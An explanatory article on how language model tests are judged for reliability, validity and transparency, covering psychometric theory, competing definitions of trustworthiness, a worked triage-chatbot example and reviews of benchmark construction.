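# Trustworthiness in language model evaluation: reliability, validity and transparency

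## What reliability, validity and transparency mean in a language model test

A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Language model evaluation means testing these systems to learn what they can do and how they behave. Developers test them before release, researchers to compare methods, and organisations before giving them work. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for scoring the answers.

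People test language models largely to decide how far to rely on them. A model's trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be relied on for a stated use, though writers on AI disagree about the definition. User trust, by contrast, is people's willingness to rely on a model, which may be higher or lower than the model deserves.

A test can justify reliance on a model only if the test itself is sound, and people judge that by three properties:

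- Measurement reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter.
- Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score.
- Transparency of results is the disclosure of items, prompts, settings, outputs and scores that lets others check and explain a result.

The theory of reliability and validity comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and traits.

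### From an item to a claim

Suppose a tester uses a benchmark of 500 math word problems to measure how well a model does school mathematics. For each problem, the tester writes a prompt containing the problem and usually some instructions, such as to put the final answer on the last line. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice of token is normally partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another.

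A scoring rule then turns each answer into a number, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a word problem, a script can compare the last line with an answer key. An essay has no key, so the tester may ask people to grade it or use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output. The tester then averages the scores. If the model gets 410 of the 500 problems right, it scores 82%.

People use the 82% to make different kinds of claims. "The model answered 82% of these problems correctly, with this prompt and these settings" records what happened. "The model can solve about 82% of school word problems" extends the result to problems that weren't in the test. "The model is good at mathematical reasoning" is about an abstract concept that the test items are supposed to reflect, which psychologists call a construct. "The model is fit to tutor children" is about a use. All four claims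 rest on the same average, but the last three need further evidence. One reason, according to Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) in *Machine Psychometrics*, is that a model may answer correctly through robust reasoning, memory of similar training examples or coincidence, and a single accuracy figure does not show which.

### How the properties come apart

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is perfectly reliable, because it shows the same figure if you weigh the same person ten times in a row. That figure is not a valid measure of the person's weight. But the scale is a valid way to track weight lost since January, because the 3 kg error cancels when you subtract one reading from another. Whether the readings are valid therefore depends on how they are interpreted.

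If a scale's readings scatter several kilograms either side of the true weight, the average of a hundred weighings may be nearly exact, but any single reading is close to useless. Validity therefore depends more on reliability than reliability does on validity. An interpretation of the long-run average can be sound despite heavy scatter, but a single score can support little interpretation.

A test can be transparent without being reliable or valid. For example, a team might publish every item, prompt and output of a quiz on the dates of famous theorems and call it a test of mathematical reasoning. Anyone could verify the score, but it would still measure recall. Publication does at least let readers look at the items and notice that they don't test reasoning.

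Conversely, a hospital might build a careful test from its own past cases, confirm that models with high scores make fewer mistakes on its wards, and keep the test secret. The hospital then has good reason to rely on the results, but outsiders have to take its word for them. Secrecy can also protect the test's validity, because published questions may have been in a model's training text and the model may reproduce the answers from memory.

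For others to check its result, the hospital would have to disclose how it ran the test. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record the provider, model, version, query date, temperature and other settings, and to archive the exact prompts, raw outputs and code. The date matters because a provider may update a model without announcing it, after which nobody can rerun the original test. Long before language models, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that a claim about what a test measures is unsubstantiated unless its evidence is public, so that other scientists can review it and offer alternative interpretations.

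### Reliability of the test and reliability of the model

In this field, "reliability" can describe either the model or the test, which causes confusion. Model reliability is how dependably the model behaves across runs, wordings and faults. Measurement reliability is a property of the testing procedure. The same run-to-run variation affects both, but it means something different in each.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides noise into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because a different, equally good set of questions would have given a somewhat different average. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

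Suppose two models both average 50% on a benchmark of 100 items. The steady model always solves the same 50 items and fails the rest, while the erratic model has an even chance of solving each item. When the benchmark is rerun, the steady model scores 50% again, but the erratic model's score varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On 100 new items of the same kind, the erratic model's expected score is still 50%, but the steady model's varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, because the new set may contain more or fewer items it can solve. The total variance is 25 squared points for each model, but it is all data noise (from the choice of items) for the steady model and all prediction noise (from randomness in the answers) for the erratic one.

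The erratic model's variation is a nuisance for someone estimating average ability, but averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 1. This doesn't help a user who asks once, because the single answer they receive is right half the time however precisely the average has been measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats consistency as a separate property to measure in agents, which are language models that act through tools over several steps. An average can hide the fact that a system approves an application on one attempt and denies the same application on the next, which is a problem for the people who depend on it.

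Settings that make test results more consistent can also make a model look more dependable than it is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical. Lin's (2027) review of psychological research on language models, *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that the settings with the highest measured reliability may be the least representative of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

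### The main forms of measurement reliability

"Conditions that should not matter" covers several kinds of condition, and psychometrics has a separate form of reliability for each.

Test-retest reliability is how little a model's scores vary, over time or by chance, when a test is repeated. To measure it, the tester gives the same model the same items again, with the same prompts and settings, and compares the scores. A new version of the model counts as a new test-taker, so this evidence no longer applies once the provider updates the model.

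A test is reliable across alternative wordings (the older term is parallel-forms reliability) if prompts that ask for the same thing produce the same result despite differences in phrasing or layout. Lin's review describes a test of moral preferences in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

Agreement between scorers matters wherever the scoring rule requires judgement. Two graders can rank essays identically but disagree on every score, as when one gives three essays 5, 6 and 7 and the other gives them 7, 8 and 9. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar pattern among seven language models that scored the same material. Averaging the models' scores preserved relative differences fairly reliably for most of the concepts scored, but agreement on absolute levels was markedly weaker. Agreement on ranking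 is enough for a leaderboard, but a rule that a system must score at least 7 before release also requires agreement on levels. When graders assign categories instead of scores, statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance.

Internal consistency is the degree to which results on a test's items agree with each other. If twenty items all reflect one concept, a model that does well on some of them should tend to do well on the others. Lin cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" in a personality questionnaire, which is a failure of internal consistency.

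The usual statistic for this last form is Cronbach's alpha, which can rise as items are added even if the items are no more consistent with one another. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, describes a test in which half the items measure one thing and half measure something unrelated. Alpha is 0.35 with four such items and 0.80 with twenty. A long benchmark that mixes two unrelated skills can therefore have a high alpha, so a high alpha does not show that a benchmark measures a single concept.

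### Random and systematic error

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of these ideas, starts from a simple sum:

observed score = stable score + random error

The stable score (the "true score" in textbooks) is what would remain if someone could repeat the test endlessly and average the results. The random error averages to zero and has no correlation with the stable score. It follows that, across a group of test-takers, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the stable scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the stable share:

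reliability = variance of stable scores ÷ variance of observed scores

If stable differences between models account for a variance of 40 squared points in their scores, and random error adds 10, reliability is 40/50, or 0.8.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between models, so it depends on the group of models as well as on the test. If the same benchmark, with the same error variance of 10, is given to closely matched models whose stable scores have a variance of only 10, reliability drops to 0.5 even though the procedure is no worse.

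Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large the effect can be. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-line checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on each line was certain, and the judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong. A version of alpha for yes-or-no scores was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, so even a scorer that never errs has a "reliability" of 0.52 on this material.

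The near match is partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that pushed its figure up. But Zhu also ran a simulation that held the error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, so a published reliability figure means little without the spread of the scores behind it.

A more serious limit of reliability is that the stable score in the classical model need not equal the ability the test's makers had in mind. The stable score also includes systematic error, which pushes scores the same way each time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) accordingly pairs random error with reliability and systematic error with validity.

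A constant bias, like the scale's extra 3 kg, does not change variances or correlations, but a bias that differs between test-takers can raise a test's reliability while making the test worse. Suppose that, in a group of models, mathematical ability contributes 30 units of variance to the scores, random error contributes 10, and another 10 come from some models having met the items during training, which we assume is unrelated to ability. The reliability is (30 + 10)/50, or 0.8, which looks respectable, but a quarter of the stable variance has nothing to do with mathematics. Replacing the leaked items lowers reliability to 30/40, or 0.75, even though it improves the test.

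Repeating a test cannot reveal this kind of error, because every repeat contains it. Lin notes that biases in a model's training text may shift its scores in a consistent direction while test-retest reliability stays high. Which errors count as random also depends on what the tester varies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes error that belongs to a particular question, such as confusing phrasing, from error due to passing circumstances, such as a tired participant. If the tester reruns the same items, confusing phrasing distorts the score each time, but the score still looks stable. Drawing new items turns much of that error into random variation that the tester can see. Detecting the rest requires comparing the test with something outside it, as one would check a scale with a known weight.

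### What unreliability does to correlations

Much of the evidence about benchmarks consists of correlations: between two benchmarks, or between a benchmark and later performance. Random error weakens these. The attenuation formula, which Ellis credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman, gives the amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

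The "true" correlation is the one between the stable scores. The formula follows from the classical model, which assumes that random errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the stable scores. The errors therefore don't change the covariance between the tests, but they do increase each test's variance. Because a correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, the errors make the observed correlation weaker than the true one.

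If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.59. A researcher who sees 0.59 may conclude that the benchmarks measure rather different things, when much of the apparent difference comes from noise in the less reliable one.

The researcher can respond in two ways, though neither removes systematic error. The first is to divide the observed correlation by the same square root, which recovers 0.8. Ellis points out that the reliabilities used in this correction must be accurate and above zero but need not be high. Alpha is risky here because it generally understates reliability and so can inflate the corrected correlation. The second is to lengthen the test. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if the added items are comparable to the old ones, a test k times as long has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),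 where ρ is the original reliability. Using four times as many items would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.86 and the observed correlation from 0.59 to 0.70.

The formula also implies that a test's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the limit is about 0.63, which the test reaches when the other measure has no random error and the stable scores correlate perfectly. The common saying that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable is therefore wrong. Lin repeats the saying as an axiom, then gives the correct limit in a sidebar.

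The saying does hold when both measures are equally unreliable. In an example from *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, both measures have a retest reliability of 0.73, so even a perfect true correlation would appear as 0.73. The saying also holds for anyone who measures validity by shared variance, the square of the correlation, because 0.63 squared is 0.40. But it is wrong about correlations in general, and it would lead a reader to dismiss benchmarks with modest reliability that can still predict something useful.

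### Validity as a judgement about an interpretation

A correlation, even a corrected one, does not establish what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 article discusses tests for which no single outcome can serve as the standard. In their example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim that the test predicts sweating, but not a claim that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might be more upset by failure.

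The investigator chooses between the readings by working out what else each would imply and checking whether it is true. In the example, the test correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible. These results support the anxiety reading over the ambition reading. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". They also denied that stability is always desirable. A test of a passing mood *should* give different results next month, so a high retest correlation would count against it.

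The 1955 article still listed construct validity as one of four types. A view that developed over the 1970s and 1980s, and is best known from a 1989 statement, combines the types into one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Messick restated this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The judgement is a matter of degree, "not all or none" (Messick, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, 1990), and later findings can change it. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also treat validity as support for an interpretation. According to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the council has published them jointly with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association since 1966.

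Psychometricians now sort the evidence into five kinds, which apply to a language model test as follows:

- Content: whether the items cover the concept, so that a mathematics test is not all algebra.
- Response processes: whether the model reaches its answers in the way the interpretation assumes, for instance by working the problem out and not by recalling it.
- Internal structure: whether the items hang together, or fall into groups, as the account of the concept predicts.
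- Relations to other variables: whether scores agree with other tests of the same concept (convergent validity), agree less with tests of different concepts (discriminant validity), and predict relevant behaviour outside the test (predictive validity).
- Consequences: what happens when people act on the scores, including effects that nobody intended.

Convergent and discriminant evidence are useful only together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should converge if both measure mathematical ability. But if MATH correlates just as well with a geography quiz, the agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Computer scientists often use a longer list by Jacobs and Wallach, which Chehbouni and colleagues adopt. Most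 of its seven components match the entries above, but it also includes face validity (the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (the results support what researchers already have reason to believe).

Messick names two main ways that an interpretation of a test score can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the concept, as when a test of medical skill contains only multiple-choice questions. Or it may also measure something outside the concept, which can make it too hard (long, convoluted wording in an arithmetic test) or too easy (a reading passage that the test-taker already knows). Messick describes this extra variance as reliable, so a score can be stable and still contain this systematic error.

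Some psychometricians object that Messick's account confuses what a score means with whether anyone ought to use it, since a test could measure arithmetic perfectly and still have bad effects in a school. Messick answered by distinguishing harms caused by a flaw in the test, which are evidence against its validity, from harms that follow an accurate measurement, which are a matter for policy. In 2004, a group led by Denny Borsboom argued for a stricter and simpler condition, that a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. In practice, the two approaches will rarely lead to different conclusions about an arithmetic test, but they do for a test of anxiety in a language model, because a questionnaire can produce orderly scores from a system that has no anxiety.

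How much evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Under Lin's 2026 workflow, someone who uses a model to sort texts into categories mainly needs to show that it agrees with human coders or a trusted set of answers, and that its results are stable if the tool will be used repeatedly. Someone who claims that the model itself has a trait must supply several forms of reliability evidence and all five kinds of validity evidence.

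## What a trustworthiness property must specify to be measurable

Before testers can show that a model is trustworthy, they have to define trustworthiness, and researchers don't agree on a definition. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) collected 2,006 publications on trust and ethics in generative AI and read the 68 whose abstracts used a form of the word "trust". They found 18 different definitions, several of them only implicit. One equates trust with understanding how a neural network behaves, another with believing that a statement is accurate, and another with a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. The eighteenth entry is a criticism of the term "trustworthy AI". Some entries describe a person's attitude and others describe the qualities of a system, so no single test could measure them all.

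### Knowledge as grounds for trust

In 1979 the linguist David Hays wrote that trust arises from "knowledge of origin" and "knowledge of functional capacity", which means knowing where a thing came from and what it can do. The position paper *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts this as a working definition and divides the knowledge into four kinds:

- Model input: what goes into an answer. Researchers once chose which features of a text a program would use. Now users type instructions in ordinary language, and the model forms its own internal representation of them.
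- Model behaviour: how the model gets from input to output. Older systems often worked in separate steps whose results a researcher could inspect, but language models usually learn a whole task at once.
- Evaluation: what the tests cover. A benchmark result supports trust on the task it tests, but people often use language models for tasks that no benchmark includes.
- Data origin: what the model learned from. Without this knowledge, a tester can't tell whether the model has already seen the test questions, or how well its training covered a user's language or subject.

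The paper applies the definition strictly and concludes that models companies offer only through an online interface make untrustworthy baselines for research, because their training data is unknown and they tend to change over time.

Knowledge about a model can give someone a reason to trust it, but doesn't make the model deserve that trust. A model could be dependable even if its company kept its origins secret, and someone who knew everything about a bad model would be right to distrust it. The four kinds of knowledge help a tester judge how widely a result applies, but they don't define which behaviour counts as trustworthy.

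### Lists of dimensions

Other researchers name the qualities that a trustworthy model should have and test each one. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later several open models, from eight perspectives. In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew eight dimensions from a review of 600 papers and tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics for AI in general in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is now revising the framework.

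The three lists overlap, but they divide the subject differently:

| Quality | NIST | Wang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of "valid and reliable" | No separate perspective | Truthfulness |
| Safety | No danger to life, health, property or the environment | Toxicity | Safe and healthy conversation, including under attack |
| Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable", with security and resilience separate | Three perspectives: hostile changes to a text, unfamiliar inputs, misleading examples | Everyday noise and unfamiliar inputs |
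| Fairness | One characteristic | Two perspectives: stereotype bias and fairness | One dimension, including stereotypes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine ethics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency and accountability | One characteristic | No | Two dimensions, without a benchmark |
| Explainability | One characteristic | No | Part of the discussion of transparency |

The lists may also use the same word for different properties. A chatbot that politely tells someone having a heart attack to lie down is unsafe by NIST's definition, because it endangers a life. It could still do well on the safety tests of Sun and colleagues, which cover toxic output, misuse, needless refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

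Some of the definitions also give a tester little to look for. Sun and colleagues' table of dimensions defines fairness as "the quality or state of being fair, especially fair or impartial treatment". Their tests supply the measurable content by checking, among other things, whether a model agrees with stereotypes and whether it predicts different salaries for different kinds of people. They say that defining machine ethics for language models is nearly infeasible, and instead test three narrower things: moral judgements, choices of action and awareness (for example, of the model's own abilities and of human emotions).

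Sun and colleagues benchmarked only six of their eight dimensions because transparency and accountability were too difficult to evaluate. They explain that different situations call for different amounts of transparency, and that an evaluation would have to consider why people want the information. The benchmark therefore leaves out transparency, even though Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues found it to be the term most often mentioned in connection with trustworthy AI. As a result, a model can do well on the benchmark while its developer discloses little. Sun and colleagues give the example of ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, which scored well although the techniques behind its results remained secret.

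NIST makes "valid and reliable" the base of its list and a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It takes both terms from engineering standards, where validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability means that the system works as it should, without failing, for a stated period under stated conditions. Both definitions describe the AI system and not the test, so showing that a model is "valid and reliable" in NIST's sense does not show that the tests used on it were. The definitions still have an advantage over a bare list of dimensions, because applying them requires naming a use, a period and a set of conditions.

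### Trust and reliance

Six of the 18 definitions in the mapping study build on a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Roger Mayer and colleagues, in which people are trustworthy to the extent that they have ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence means wishing someone well, and one of the works that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues reviewed warns that ascribing benevolence to technology treats it as a person.

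Philosophers have a related dispute about whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it. You may be annoyed if your alarm clock fails, but you might feel betrayed if a friend promised to wake you and forgot. Many philosophers take this possibility of betrayal as the mark of trust. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI doesn't meet the main accounts of trust, because it lacks the emotions needed to show goodwill, which some accounts require, and can't be held responsible, which others require. A third kind of account requires only a reasoned prediction that the other party will perform well. AI can satisfy that, but Ryan considers it an account of reliance. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

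Onora O'Neill's account of trustworthiness, which mainly concerns people and institutions, puts less weight on feelings. O'Neill argues that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust, and that people place trust well when they have evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. A tester can look for competence and reliability in a model, but honesty is harder to test because it usually implies a speaker who believes one thing and could say another. C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects as well as other people, because one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts a rope by no longer asking whether it will hold, and people can trust software in the same way.

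Measuring trustworthiness does not require settling most of this dispute. A model can deserve to be relied on for a stated use without having any goodwill, and the evidence that it deserves this reliance is the same whichever side is right.

Accountability is an exception. Sun and colleagues believe that language models should explain and justify their own behaviour, while NIST directs its advice on accountability to developers and deployers. A model may produce a fluent justification of a mistake, but it can't compensate the victim or withdraw the product. Testing its explanations would therefore not show whether any organisation answers for its errors.

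People's use of a system does not show that they trust it, let alone that it deserves trust. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, point to evidence that people may keep relying on a system they judge untrustworthy if they have no alternative. Others avoid systems they recognise as trustworthy.

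### From a concept to a score

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure a concept such as "safety". It adapts a framework from political science with four levels: a background concept, a systematized concept, measurement instruments and measurements. Its running example is text that demeans social groups.

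The background concept is everything people might mean by the phrase. It includes every social group and every view of what demeans a group, even when those views conflict.

The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to something observable. In the example, the team first chooses groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then takes a published definition, which covers dehumanizing or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too broad to be counted directly, so the team looks to research on language for patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how many times the pattern occurs in an output. The output's score is the sum of its indicators.

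The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials for obtaining those counts. The team has to decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid online workers will read the outputs. It also has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the readers, run pilot studies and choose a procedure for adding up the results.

The measurements are the numbers produced by applying the instruments to a set of outputs. The team must specify the population from which those outputs are drawn. To learn what a typical user will encounter, the team could take a random sample of outputs from ordinary use. For developing protections, outputs from hostile use may be more informative. An unreleased system has no users to sample from, and replaying messages from another system's users won't work, because what people type depends on the replies they have already received.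 The team could simulate users, but would then need to check that the simulation resembles real use.

Keeping the levels separate helps people locate a disagreement. If disabled people object that the patterns omit a common one, calling people with disabilities "inspirational", the fault is in the systematized concept, and more careful readers won't correct it. A software bug that leaves one pattern out of the sum is a fault in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues argue that a written definition also lets users, policymakers and members of the groups debate the concept, since few of them could do that by inspecting code.

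Small scoring choices can change the conclusion. In a shorter 2024 version of the paper, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marks whether each output contains any of the patterns, but doesn't count them. For example, two systems might each produce 100 outputs, with system A making one demeaning remark in each of ten outputs and system B making ten in each of two. B is twice as bad by total count (20 remarks against 10), but A is five times as bad by share of outputs affected (10% against 2%). Neither ranking is wrong, but someone worried about how many users will see such a remark would prefer B.

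Wallach and colleagues support the framework with argument and examples, but do not report an experiment showing that tests built this way predict behaviour better than other tests. They say that the framework will often reveal a test's shortcomings without fixing them. They make a good case that developers should not rely solely on checking a test against a labelled dataset, because the labels also came from a measurement procedure, which may have had the same faults.

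### A worked example: safe triage advice

Suppose a health service wants to offer the public a chatbot for triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The chatbot asks about symptoms and tells people where to go. The background concept is "safe triage advice". Some people take this to mean catching every emergency, while others also include not frightening patients and not filling hospitals with people who could have stayed at home.

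The service might define advice as safe if it directs a person to care at least as urgent as emergency doctors would choose, given everything the person could have told them. The last clause makes the chatbot responsible for asking about symptoms that the person didn't mention.

The intended users are adults who write from home in English, and no clinician reads the conversations. The service excludes children and pregnant women, for whom it has other arrangements. If a nurse checked each piece of advice before passing it on, the same errors would do less harm, so a chatbot that is unfit for unsupervised use might still be fit for use with a nurse.

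The main indicator is whether the chatbot misses an emergency. On its own, this would favour a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital, so the service also records needless emergency referrals. A third indicator, whether the chatbot asked about the relevant warning signs, helps explain the misses.

Emergencies are rare. If they make up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20, and a chatbot that never recognised an emergency would still classify 98% of conversations correctly. The service therefore samples 400 emergencies and 600 other cases and reports a separate error rate for each group. It draws both from records of real calls, including vague and misleading descriptions, because textbook cases that list every symptom would represent a different population.

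For the scoring, actors play the patients and reveal some symptoms only if the chatbot asks. Three emergency doctors independently judge how urgent each case is, and if they disagree, the service uses the most urgent verdict. A real patient has one conversation, so only one run of each case counts towards the error rates. Further runs of some cases show how often the advice changes.

The service will open the chatbot to the public only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of emergencies go unrecognised. With 400 emergencies, the chatbot can miss at most three. Six misses would be a rate of 1.5%, which is below the limit, but a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would miss six or fewer about 31% of the time by chance. The 2% limit is itself a judgement. A chatbot that misses 2% would be an improvement if the existing telephone line misses 4%, but a step back if the line misses 0.5%.

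### What the property has to state

No single source here lists everything that a trustworthiness property must state. The following list is a synthesis of the definitions that NIST uses, the framework of Wallach and colleagues, and the triage example:

- The system: which model and version, with which instructions, tools and safeguards. A result for a bare model may not hold for a product built on it.
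- The use: who will rely on the system, for what, under which conditions and for how long.
- The behaviour: which observable outputs count as success or failure, and why they reflect the concept.
- The population: which inputs or conversations the result should extend to, and how the tester sampled them.
- The scoring: who or what judges each output, and how the judgements combine into a number.
- The standard: what result is good enough for which decision. A researcher who only wants to compare two models can leave this out.

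"The chatbot is safe" specifies none of the six. The health service could instead claim that version 3 of its chatbot, with its current instructions, misses fewer than 2% of the emergencies that adults describe to the service, as judged by three emergency doctors, and that this is good enough for public use over the next year. This claim is narrower, but an outsider can tell what evidence would show it to be false.

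A developer whose general-purpose model has thousands of uses may find properties this specific impractical and make a broader claim instead, such as that the model is "safe". The developer then has to show that results from the uses it tested carry over to the others.

### One overall trust score

Someone choosing a model may still want a single number, because they have to pick one model and few buyers have time to weigh eight scores. Sun and colleagues also found that trustworthiness rankings often mirrored leaderboards of general ability. If the dimensions are largely correlated, averaging them loses little information.

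The scores that Wang and colleagues published test this argument. They rated eight models from 0 to 100 on each of their perspectives, where higher is better, and no model came first on all of them. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any set of scores. For three of the models, the published figures can be combined in different ways:

| Model | Mean of all eight scores | Mean of the three robustness scores | Lowest score |
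|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 74.7 | 60.7 | 40.6 (machine ethics) |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 47.0 (toxicity) |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 76.5 | 41.0 (toxicity) |

Each model comes first in one column. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, ranks first by plain mean. A buyer who mainly cares about robustness would choose GPT-4. The last column follows NIST's remark that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and GPT-3.5 ranks first there. That ranking assumes that 41 for toxicity is about as bad as 41 for machine ethics, though the two scales share only their end points.

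Llama 2's lead in the first column depends on its perfect score for fairness. Without that score, GPT-3.5 would lead by 71.7 to 71.1. The fairness score measures how evenly a model's positive predictions fall across groups, so a model that made the same prediction for everyone would get 100. Wang and colleagues caution that a high fairness score also indicates weaker predictive ability.

Some of the eight scores average results from very different situations. GPT-4's toxicity score of 41 combines about 76 under ordinary system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) with about 7 under system prompts designed to provoke toxic output. The first figure matters to a company whose own staff write the system prompts and the second to one that lets strangers write them, so the combined score doesn't describe either company's situation.

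An overall score makes sense once someone has chosen a specific use and can say how much each kind of failure matters. The health service might decide that one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless referrals and rank chatbots accordingly. A different service may need different weights, and if test makers publish the separate scores, each user can apply their own.

### What users' ratings can establish

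A single score would also be easier to defend if the dimensions all reflected one underlying quality, as they appear to in users' opinions of language models. Yankouskaya and colleagues turned the eight dimensions of *TrustLLM* into a questionnaire, PT-LLM-8, with one statement for each. They replaced machine ethics with compliance with laws and regulations because they could not word the original so that users could judge it reliably. In 2025, 752 people in the UK rated the model they used most, from 0 to 10, on statements that began "I trust my primary LLM will", including one about handling personal data securely and another about giving unbiased and fair responses.

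The eight ratings behaved as a single dimension, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. For eight items, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.53 between items. The questionnaire is therefore internally consistent, which is useful for its stated purpose of measuring *perceived* trustworthiness.

The result does not show that the models are trustworthy. Alpha here describes how people differ from one another. Those who rate privacy highly tend to rate fairness highly too. Alpha could be 0.90 even if all 752 people had rated the same model, or if everyone's ratings were two points too high. Most users can't see how a company stores their data or how a model treats other groups of people, so their ratings may agree because they answer several of the questions from one general impression, whether or not it is accurate.

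The sample may also lean towards satisfied users. Yankouskaya and colleagues required participants to use their model almost daily or rely on it significantly, so anyone who had given up on language models would not have qualified. To check the scale, they compared the ratings with personality traits, self-rated competence and patterns of use. These comparisons help show what kind of attitude the scale measures, but they don't show whether the models leaked data or gave false answers.

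The researchers distinguish judging a system's qualities from being willing to rely on it, but every statement begins with "I trust", so respondents may have reported either. The number of dimensions found also depends on the questions. The scale in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (2025) covers both emotional and rational sides of trust, and separates closeness to a model from reliance on it.

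Ratings like these are more informative when the models themselves are also tested. If users rate a model highly for privacy but a sound test finds that it leaks personal data, the two results together are evidence of misplaced trust, which neither could show alone.

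## Reviews of how published benchmarks are built and justified

Researchers who publish benchmarks have to define what they are testing, just as the health service in the triage example had to define safe advice before it could test a chatbot. Several reviews have examined how researchers do this. The most detailed, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), recorded how the makers of 445 benchmarks defined, built, scored and justified their tests.

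### The links from concept to claim

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a chain that starts with a concept, which they call a phenomenon. A task represents the phenomenon, a metric scores performance on the task, and the scores support a claim. This chain is similar to the four-level framework in the previous section, but simpler.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems written in words. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which means that an answer counts only if it is the same as the one in the key. Each link can break:

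- Concept to task: GSM8K's makers say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model may fail because it misread the problem. The problems also require arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but a tester who leaves it out may get a different score.
- Task to items: a model may have met the problems in training. When other researchers tested models on new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, which probably means that some models had seen the originals.
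- Task to metric: exact match gives no credit for sound reasoning with a slip in the last multiplication. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the scoring software then works out.
- Score to claim: a high score supports a claim about grade-school mathematics. A claim about logical reasoning in general needs more evidence.

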